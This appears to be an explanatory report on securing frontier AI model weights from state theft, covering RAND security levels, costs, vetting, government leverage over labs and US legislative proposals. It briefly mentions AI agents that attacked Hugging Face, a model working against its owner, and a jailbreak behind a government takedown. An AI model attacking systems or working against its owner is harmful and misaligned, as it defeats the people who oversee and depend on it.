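Each enclave must fit inside one facility. This is a serious restriction because a lab may want to train one model across several distant data centres, which would have to exchange large volumes of updates. Direct network links between enclaves are forbidden, and any transfer too large for the permitted connection must travel on encrypted physical media. One speculative suggestion is for couriers to carry the updates between sites once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule might prevent such training altogether, and ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough.

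Under RAND's 2024 benchmark, a lab at SL3 stores the finished model file on dedicated, centrally managed machines. Guards or locks protect the building at all times, and staff routinely search it for unauthorised devices. At SL5, the lab keeps the file in a Red Zone, where two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside, and top-tier staff must escort visitors and vendors. There is also no way to recover a lost encryption key. A backup key would give thieves another way in, but without one, the lab could lose access to its own model.

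Once the model is in use, customers at SL3 can still reach it over the internet, but the lab limits how many queries each account makes and blocks suspicious ones. At SL5 the weights stay in the enclave, and a physical device caps how fast data can leave. The cap works because the weight file is far larger than the text the model produces. A two-terabyte weight file, for example, is 16 trillion bits, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry out in about 27 minutes. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take 185 days even if it used the whole connection, and the lab would have that long to notice. Yet one megabit per second can carry about 20,000 English words per second, enough for about 5,000 people to read the model's answers at normal speed.

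A cap like this slows theft but doesn't make it impossible, and it would fail if the model were small compared with its legitimate output. It does little to protect algorithmic insights, since a page describing a new training method would pass through in a fraction of a second. It also doesn't rule out distillation, so the draft treats the model's answers as something to protect.

A lab can't sell public access to a model on the isolated network, because that network has no connection to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect a lab with automated research to gain more from using the model itself than from serving customers. RAND identified the same problem in 2024 and called for research into hardware that would let a lab run a public service and still meet SL5. For now, a company that wants the highest security has to give up selling access to its best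 model.

The draft allows AI agents to write and run research experiments, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves. This would limit the harm from agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. This version has no defences designed specifically for a model that works against its owner, although many of the defences against foreign spies would help.

### What it costs

The best estimate of the cost of SL5 comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study. Nevo proposed that the US government and industry jointly build full-scale SL5 facilities, and estimated that they would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure covers entire data centres, so it doesn't show how much security adds to the cost. Nevo recommended starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites could test the technology and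 house a model found to be dangerous after training.

SL3 takes far less time to reach, at six to 12 months. RAND warned in 2024 that cost and effort rise steeply with each level, and that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of convenience and productivity than the levels below it.

How much security slows research is harder to estimate. The experts RAND interviewed gave widely differing estimates, and they disagreed most about the measures most likely to hurt productivity and collaboration. For example, some thought strict limits on the rate of output were extremely useful and almost painless, while others thought them useless and ruinous. The effect probably depends largely on the kind of work. A researcher who already sends finished jobs to a cluster would lose some time waiting for approval. One who studies a model by trying something, looking at the result and trying again would lose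 much more under the ban on interactive coding.

### Which level have the labs reached?

Outsiders mostly see what a company promises, and in 2025 Nevo found the promises of two leading labs too weak. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, which would leave those models vulnerable to cybercrime syndicates and insiders. On Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was criticizing what the companies had published by 2025, which doesn't establish how secure either was then or is in late 2026.

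The labs' actual security may be better than what they have promised. Many of the experts in RAND's 2024 study understood that AI developers and other organisations had already adopted many of the lower-level measures. The labs' security chiefs have also taken an interest in the top level. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief for contributing to their draft standard, but note that neither necessarily endorses all of it. These contributions don't show that either lab meets the standard.

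Outsiders would have trouble checking a lab's claim to have reached a particular security level. RAND published its benchmarks in 2024 without a body to certify that companies meet them. It also advises labs at SL4 and above to treat the details of how they protect their weights as sensitive, and a lab that did so would withhold much of the evidence an outsider needs. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would approve its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any real assurance compared with government approval.

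The move to SP 800-53 should make checking easier, because an assessor can ask for proof of each control. But a lab can satisfy every control and still have a weakness that none of them covers. A more direct test is to have skilled people try to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded, elite outside team that can see the system's design and code and also tests what an insider could do. A failed attempt by such a team is better evidence of security than a completed checklist, though few hired teams could match a state's budget, patience or stock of secret software flaws.

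## Why would private companies need government to be secure?

A lab can reach SL3 largely by itself, but keeping out a hostile state is harder. People who want government involved argue that companies lack some of the powers and knowledge they would need, that they have too little reason to pay for security that mostly protects other people, and that a company that slows down to secure itself may fall behind rivals that don't. The first argument is a reason for government to offer help, and the other two are reasons to require security from companies that would not choose it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

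### Powers and knowledge that companies lack

An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service is planning an operation against a lab before the lab sees any sign of it. The agency can intercept communications and recruit sources abroad, which a private company cannot lawfully do. But to pass on the full warning, it needs someone at the lab with a security clearance and an accredited room where that person can read it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) notes that Google already handles classified data but that newer labs may lack the facilities. Even with the facilities, the cleared employee can't share the warning freely with colleagues, who may include the engineers responsible for fixing the weakness. An agency can partly solve this with a "tearline", a declassified extract that describes the threat without revealing the source.

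Companies may get less from this intelligence than the argument suggests. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, though few of them worked at AI labs at the time. Interviewees complained that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with too many agencies. One industry expert said the government shared too much short-term technical data, which companies could often get themselves. Executives had more use for an assessment of which states were after their models and how hard those states were trying, because it would help companies decide how much to spend.

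Staff vetting more clearly requires government help. An employer can question candidates, call references and search public records, but it has no right to check names against secret files on foreign intelligence services. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a hostile state. They suggest that labs may need to take on classified contracts, arrange for government to share information, or seek new legal authority. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also proposes exploring ways to extend parts of the clearance system to private employment.

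One precedent is the chemical industry, where high-risk plants once had to screen staff against the federal terrorist watchlist. The programme identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access to chemical facilities. This suggests that government records can reveal risks an employer would miss, although suspected links are not proof, and a terrorist watchlist is not designed to find spies.

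Government can also test a lab's defences by attacking them as a foreign state would. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's systems in this way. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, according to Mitch and colleagues' review of providers' websites. A lab could pay a private team to keep testing for longer, but it could not buy the classified reports on foreign hacking methods that some government teams use to imitate China and Russia.

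The argument that companies need the government's capabilities is strongest for secret information and legal authority, and much weaker for technical skill. Companies pay better and move faster than agencies, so they should be able to hire the experts they lack. CISA lost members of its attack team to cuts in early 2025, and the Defense Department's teams have long had trouble keeping staff. Government experts also change employers. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency (NSA), contributed to the SL5 draft. But a lab that hires a former official does not get the agency's current intelligence or legal powers.

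### Governments lose secrets too

Neither public nor private ownership guarantees good security. Governments have lost some of their most sensitive information. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a top secret clearance, leaked a large collection of NSA documents. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which ran most of the US government's background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) mentions that theft alongside the loss of data on about half of all Americans by Equifax, a private credit-reporting company.

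The two government failures still matter if government is to vet lab staff or test labs' defences. Snowden had passed the sort of vetting that many people want for lab staff. The stolen personnel files included the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. A foreign intelligence service could use these to choose people to recruit or blackmail. If government vetted AI researchers, it would hold similar files on them. A government test of a lab's defences would also produce a report on the lab's weaknesses, and any agency that kept a copy would have to protect it.

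This is a serious objection to any plan for agencies to hold model weights themselves. It is a weaker objection to standards, warnings or vetting, because the lab would still hold the weights. A breach at the agency could expose staff and make a later attack easier, but the thieves would not get the model.

### Who bears the loss

A company deciding how much to spend on security considers what a theft would cost it. If a hostile state used a stolen model to attack hospitals or design weapons, most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality. Mitch and colleagues describe the same problem at chemical plants, where theft or sabotage may harm the neighbours more than the owner. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. Mitch and colleagues also cite research by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb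 and Lei Zhou on how such externalities lead companies to underinvest in cybersecurity.

A company could make a sensible business decision that leaves society as a whole worse off. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing its weights to a foreign state, and could cut that chance to 5 per cent by spending $400 million a year. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else another $10 billion.

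| Invented figures, per year | For the company | For everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a theft occurs | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Expected loss at a 20% chance | $400 million | $2.4 billion |
| Expected loss at a 5% chance | $100 million | $600 million |
| Benefit of better security | $300 million | $1.8 billion |
| Cost of better security | $400 million | $400 million |
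| Net result | $100 million worse off | $1.4 billion better off |

The company declines, even though the spending would prevent losses worth more than four times its cost.

A subsidy of a little over $100 million a year would change the company's decision. So would a fine of about $670 million for each theft, which would raise the company's loss per theft to $2.67 billion, 15 per cent of which is $400 million. But a fine works only if the theft is detected, and if the authorities detected one theft in ten, the fine would have to be about $6.7 billion to have the same effect. Because theft of information is so hard to notice, requiring security measures in advance may be more practical than punishing companies for losing their weights.

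Labs might not need government to be secure, because they already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. If the weights were stolen, a lab could lose the advantage it paid to build and the confidence of its customers and investors. In the example, the company would willingly pay for the security if it stood to lose more than $2.67 billion from a theft. Several leading labs have also voluntarily published security frameworks, and they have the money and skilled staff to carry them out.

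However, how much a company loses depends partly on who the thief is. A rival that stole the weights and sold a cheaper service would take customers away. An intelligence agency that ran the model in secret might take none, and the company might never learn of the theft. Companies therefore probably have the least commercial incentive to defend against the attackers that governments fear most. Mitch and colleagues likewise doubt that the market will produce enough protection against highly capable states. They cite former employees of leading labs who said the labs were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow progress. These accounts are evidence of attitudes at the time, but they do not show how much any lab should have spent on security.

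No one knows the actual chance of theft or how much it would harm outsiders. A government that set security requirements would also have to estimate both, and if it guessed too high, it could demand more security than the risk justified. Theft would also do less harm to outsiders if the thief could soon download an equally good model for free.

Security research can also have positive externalities. If one lab paid to develop and test a more secure AI chip, its competitors could eventually buy the same chip, so each lab has a reason to wait for another to pay. Government funding avoids that wait. The Institute for Security and Technology says the SL5 Task Force plans to propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, which funds advanced research for the Pentagon.

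### The cost of going first

Even a lab that wants to spend more on security may worry about falling behind competitors that don't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two labs are level and that serious security measures would delay each lab's next model by two months. If only one lab adopts them, it falls two months behind and may lose customers, investors and researchers to the other. If both adopt them, they stay level, so each might welcome a rule that bound them both while refusing to act alone. Mitch and colleagues argue more generally that common standards reduce the competitive disadvantage of investing in security, as long as companies trust that their competitors must meet them too.

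Government doesn't necessarily have to write or enforce the standard. Payment card companies created their own security standard for everyone who handles card data, and an industry body still runs it. The electricity industry relied for years on voluntary standards for keeping the grid running, but some companies didn't fully comply, and the body that oversaw the standards asked for legal powers. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

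AI labs may find voluntary agreement even harder. The labs with the most to gain from ignoring a standard could stay out, and those that joined would have to decide whether to continue at a disadvantage. Mitch and colleagues judge that, of the compliance schemes they consider, industry-run certification would offer the weakest incentives to take part. But they think companies might follow rules they had helped to write more conscientiously than rules imposed on them.

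A national standard also does not apply to foreign competitors. On Raschka's figures, a two-month delay would take up about two-thirds of the closed models' 93-day lead over Moonshot. Theft of the weights would eliminate the whole lead at once. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of theft, and on whether it happens once, while the lab adapts, or with every model.

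Strict standards could weaken competition at home too. A company with billions of dollars can pay for secure buildings and full-time security staff more easily than a start-up can. If requirements rose with a model's capability, most small developers would avoid the strictest ones, but a small company that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually have to meet them.

### Would the rules keep up?

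Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, argued in August 2026 that regulation would strangle growth and innovation in AI, and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" its approval. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that he wanted a flexible framework that encourages industry and government to share information.

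Chemical security lends some support to his warning. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants considered it irrelevant by then. The programme's 18 standards already specified outcomes and left the method to companies, which is the usual remedy for outdated rules, but the guidance still became outdated. The programme's legal authority then expired in 2023. Even flexible rules need an agency with enough staff, money and political support to maintain them.

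Most security measures, however, take longer than forty-eight hours to become outdated. RAND's 2026 controls for SL3 are based on the fifth revision of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which dates from September 2020. Requirements to limit copies of the weights, or to have two people approve sensitive actions, should last through many generations of models, while defences against new ways of manipulating a model will become outdated much faster. Mitch and colleagues also warn that a government may lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving field, and that companies may do only enough to satisfy a checklist. They could not say which of the existing schemes produced the best security, because there was little public data on how secure companies became.

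### Would researchers leave?

Many of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. If work on frontier models required an ordinary security clearance, those who are not US citizens would be excluded. They might take jobs in other countries, which would slow the American labs the policy was meant to protect. Vetting also takes time, and the agency that handles federal clearances had a substantial backlog in 2025, although it was shrinking.

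Instead of issuing formal clearances, government could check whether candidates have links to a foreign intelligence service, tell the lab what it found, and let the lab decide what access to allow. Mitch and colleagues think this might work for foreign nationals, but the responsible agency would need new legal authority. The damage to recruitment would also depend on how many jobs required vetting. Checks on the few dozen people who can copy the weights would affect far fewer researchers than checks on everyone who knows a valuable algorithmic insight.

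Vetting has limits even for the people it covers. Records can be incomplete or out of date, so a check may wrongly count against an innocent candidate, who may be unable to see or challenge a secret file. Checks designed to find terrorists and spies may also miss an employee who is careless or wants money. Linwei Ding joined Google about three years before he began copying its files, so even a perfect check when he was hired might have found nothing.

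### Leverage over the labs

A government that helps guard a lab may also gain power over it. The best test of this concern is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over the use of a model rather than its security.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the designations allowed the government to forbid contractors to use the company's products.

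Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the designation made under a defence procurement law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she also found it to be unlawful retaliation. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

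On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this wording requires malice. The majority disagreed, saying the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

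The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any closed model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges still thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models, and most update them. The same control that lets a developer stop a criminal from using its model also lets it refuse its own government, and the majority treated that possibility as a security risk.

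The ruling covers only work for the Defense Department, and it may not be final. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request, while a think tank aligned with President Trump opposed it. The administration asked the court on 18 November to deny the request, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

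The Pentagon had leverage over Anthropic because it was a customer, not because it helped guard the company's models. A lab can therefore come under pressure even if it refuses government help with security. But accepting that help would add to the pressure. If a lab's most secure facility relied on staff with government clearances, officials could halt its work by withdrawing the staff's clearances. They could also withhold intelligence about a coming attack.

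Congress could reduce this danger by defining when officials may withdraw help and by giving labs a right to a hearing beforehand and an appeal afterward. But these protections might be weakest in a crisis. The appeals court excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic a proper hearing beforehand partly because of the urgency of national security, noting that the Iran War began within days of the dispute. A lab could keep more independence by certifying its own facilities, as the SL5 draft allows, though outsiders would trust that certification less.

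## What have people proposed that government should do?

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report that cites two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, the labs might stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence agency. Proposals for closing that gap range from an agency that helps labs on request to a state-directed national project. In general, proposals that give officials more power to make a lab secure also give them more power over everything else it does.

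### Help that a lab can ask for

The lightest of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues compare leaves companies to regulate themselves. Government agencies would help write security standards, share intelligence, and open their testing and vetting programmes to AI labs, but no company would have to take part. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach low for security because it would reach only the labs that chose to engage, and only in certain areas. Its advantage is that it places no burden on developers.

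*After Mythos*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more specific. It calls on the NSA to extend an existing partnership with industry to AI developers, data centres and any other infrastructure that houses frontier weights. The agency's AI Security Center would then help detect and analyse threats for companies that volunteered. For example, if the NSA knew which servers a foreign intelligence service used, it could warn a data centre that one of its machines was contacting them. Each company would have to decide how much to show the agency, because traffic on a public AI service includes customers' private questions.

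IAPS also wants agencies and companies to launch a small pilot for secure inference (running a finished model to get answers from it) to find out whether advanced security is feasible and what it costs. Nevo suggested something similar in 2025. Such a pilot could replace some guesswork about how much security slows a lab down, but it would provide little evidence of how much security hinders researchers who train and alter models.

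Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants an AI threat fusion centre, where government and companies would combine what they know. Her example of what happens without one is the government's action against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, when officials forced the company to take down its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, and it restored access on 30 June after an agreement with the government. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the two sides had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went along.

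Hersman is concerned mainly with people who misuse a model, and she thinks the largest gap in information sharing is in biology. Companies and agencies already exchange warnings about cyberattacks, at least at the unclassified level. They have no established way to do so for biological threats, where much of what government knows about hostile actors is highly classified. A lab that tests its model for dangerous biological knowledge may therefore not know which abilities a hostile programme lacks. A channel for sharing this information could also carry warnings about theft, and knowing what a foreign intelligence service wants would help a lab decide which models to guard most closely.

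Several agencies are already involved in this work. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The paper proposes that the Department of Homeland Security lead preparations for emergencies caused by AI. Companies have complained about dealing with too many agencies, so a fusion centre would help if it replaced some of these contacts, but otherwise it would add to the problem.

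American states and cities set up earlier fusion centres after the attacks of September 2001 to share intelligence about terrorism, but a Senate subcommittee found in 2012 that they had contributed little of value to federal counterterrorism. A centre for AI should be easier to run because it would serve a handful of companies instead of thousands of police forces, but it would be useless if agencies shared only what the labs already knew.

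Taxpayers would presumably pay for most of this help. Nobody would check whether a lab acted on a warning or fixed the weaknesses a government red team had found. A developer that requested help would also remain free to publish its model's weights. The NSA could still help it prevent tampering before release, but the public would then be paying to protect a file that would soon be available to everyone.

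### Standards that a lab would have to meet

Industry-run certification lies between advice and law. In the version Mitch and colleagues outline, developers choose whether to join a consortium, but members must follow its rules. A third party audits each member, a committee reviews the result, and a public registry lists the companies that pass. The consortium can suspend a member or withdraw its certificate, but a lab willing to lose the certificate can ignore the rules.

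Their government-enforced option removes that choice. Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department with authority over every developer of high-risk, general-purpose AI. A developer would register its model and assess its own security, and the regulator would assign it to a risk tier. The developer would then submit a security plan for approval and inspection. After that, it would have to undergo regular audits, report incidents, file quarterly risk reports and let the government try to break in. Penalties would rise in stages, up to an order to suspend operations.

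This is the only one of the four options that Mitch and colleagues rate high for security, because its requirements would explicitly address threats from hostile states and no high-risk developer could opt out. It also places the heaviest burden on industry. Their ratings are judgements based partly on seven compliance regimes in American industries such as nuclear power and health care. No country has yet applied such a regime to AI labs for long enough to test the ratings.

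*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing inspectors permanently inside the labs. It models its approach on how the United States handles nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Within six months, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly publish a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

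Agencies would have to decide which of RAND's security levels each hazard level requires, because a hazard level describes how much harm a model could do rather than how strong an attacker the lab can stop. A small model trained on biological data could need SL4 even if it lagged well behind frontier models in everything else.

Under the framework, teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. While a company is still building a model, the examiners would test whether the safeguards protect it from theft and misuse. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. The Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories, and federal examiners already work inside the largest banks.

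Permanent examiners would learn far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they might not act on what they found. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. Examiners with full access to a frontier model could also become insider threats. They would need at least as much vetting as the staff they were checking, and a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit them by offering money to supplement a government salary.

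*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* does not settle who pays for the examiners, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it oversees and an AI regulator could do the same. The framework also does not mention open release, which conflicts with its requirements. An examiner can hardly certify that a company is protecting a model from theft when the company is about to publish the weights. Whoever wrote the safeguards would have to decide at which hazard level publication becomes unacceptable.

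The framework's third part deals with AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Suppliers would have to document risks, submit to independent tests and disclose serious security incidents. Those that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented their systems could face civil liability for the resulting harm. The threat of liability might persuade a company to report a theft it had discovered, but it could also discourage companies from looking closely for thefts, unless the law punished poor monitoring as well as concealment.

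The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also discusses who should check powerful models. It concerns the classified tests that a June 2026 executive order set up. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and take no money from the developers they would assess.

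The proposal is about testing models, but lab security has the same problem, since the SL5 draft lets a company's own officers approve its facilities. A research centre could inspect them, so that the company wouldn't have to show its defences to a commercial auditor that also works for its competitors. The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. Those criteria should include how well a partner guards its access.

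### Rules on release and rules on theft

Congress has concentrated on what happens just before a company releases a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act is the strictest on release because developers would need a licence before releasing any advanced model.

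Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. It would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but they could deploy it if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

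Model weights can be stolen before release, because they exist as checkpoints throughout training and the finished model can sit on a lab's servers for months while staff test it. A government review could lengthen that period and would give more people access. Licensing is better suited to controlling open release than to preventing theft, because it gives officials a last chance to object before a developer publishes weights it cannot recall. It would protect against theft only if the licence also required the lab to meet a security standard before training began.

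In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests a law that would require companies to stop the theft of their model weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights, although nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. The threat of a halt to training would give labs a strong reason to spend on security. But no lab can prove that theft has stopped, so the law would need a test that a company could pass, such as an independent assessment at SL4.

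The law would also have to say how it applied to companies that publish their weights, since their finished weights are already public and can't be stolen. Exempting these companies would let them avoid the cost of security by releasing their models openly, while covering them would force them to guard models they intended to give away.

Wiblin expects measures against theft to attract support from both parties. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If the president vetoed the bill, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

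Feldman and colleagues address their eight proposals to the president instead. A president can direct intelligence agencies, set terms for federal contracts and offer public land without waiting for a new law. But the next president can reverse those decisions just as quickly, so they are hard to rely on when a lab must plan its buildings years ahead.

Groups more concerned with public safety than espionage also support binding rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate to have government, not companies, set enforceable standards. They wanted mandatory, independent audits and argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. In War on the Rocks (2025), a longtime critic of excessive government secrecy argued that transparency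 also has limits as a defence when China might overtake the United States through espionage or sabotage. A public safety audit might not cover security against theft, but the same inspectors could examine both.

### What the labs want

Some labs have asked for regulation. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules, and calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework was most developed on pre-emption, under which federal law would override state laws, and much vaguer about how to measure a model's dangers, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessing.

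Pre-emption of state laws would help OpenAI as soon as it passed, because the company would no longer have to follow different rules in different states. But the measurements and assessors that might constrain the company would take years to develop. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place, as the coalition of public interest groups had asked.

Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes another commercial motive. Chinese companies are giving away models that cost less to run than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so rules that restrict open-weight models could protect the American companies' sales. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people at these companies genuinely believe in the dangers, but that commercial considerations also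 matter a great deal.

The labs' interest is a reason to look at which rules they support, though it does not make their argument about theft wrong. A lab that asked only for limits on open models, and not for strict security inspections of its own buildings, would be asking its competitors to bear a burden rather than accepting one itself.

### Security as a condition of contracts, land or power

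Government can also get developers to accept security requirements by offering something in return. Mitch and colleagues suggest an AI version of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. A developer would write a security plan, pass an independent assessment and receive an authorisation, which the government could suspend or revoke. The White House budget office could start this through its policy on federal purchasing, without a new regulator.

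The requirements would have three tiers, based partly on how sensitive the government's data was. That would protect the data better than the model, because a lab could run its government service in a well-guarded facility while keeping a second copy of the same weights on less secure commercial servers. To stop theft of the weights, the authorisation would have to cover every copy.

Contracts may also be too small an incentive. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. Nevo put the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. A company would not build them to win contracts of that size, though it might agree to meet SL3.

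Government can also bargain with land, electricity and loans, because every large lab needs data centres. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded to the White House's 2025 request for ideas by proposing federal lending and faster permits for data centres whose owners accepted enhanced security. The public would share the cost by bearing some of the risk of the loans, which the companies would have to repay. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, noted that a January 2025 executive order had begun to make federal sites available for AI data centres, and separately called for stronger security at data centres and for high-risk models.

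This approach suits the timetable for SL5 because a developer has to plan for that level before construction, which is also when it most needs a permit and a loan. The government would have less leverage once the building was running, so the agreement would have to allow later inspections and set consequences for failing them.

Security conditions on a data centre also allow open release. IFP proposed the conditions in the same submission that advised the government to support American open-source AI. A company could train a model in a secure data centre and then publish the weights. The security would still have guarded against tampering and the theft of unpublished methods, but it would have done very little for a lender worried only about foreign access to the finished model.

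Ownership would give the government more lasting influence over AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump said his team would look into AI companies giving the American public a stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes both as plans for sharing wealth or control, not as security measures. As a shareholder, the government would profit when a company cut costs, including spending on security. The AI critic Gary Marcus warned that foreigners would no longer trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government.

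### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state direction in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, within a few years. He argued that no start-up could protect a technology that might decide the balance of power between states, and predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to work with the state much as large defence contractors do, rather than be nationalised outright, and thought they might merge their research teams.

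Aschenbrenner's proposed security measures resemble the top of RAND's scale. Training clusters would have no connection to the internet, researchers would work in rooms built for classified information, and everyone would undergo intensive vetting. He was at least as worried about algorithmic insights as about weights. A national project would protect insights more directly than a rule about storing weights, because the people who know them would work inside the same secure facilities. Aschenbrenner has since run an investment fund based on his view of AI's future, so he stands to gain if others share it.

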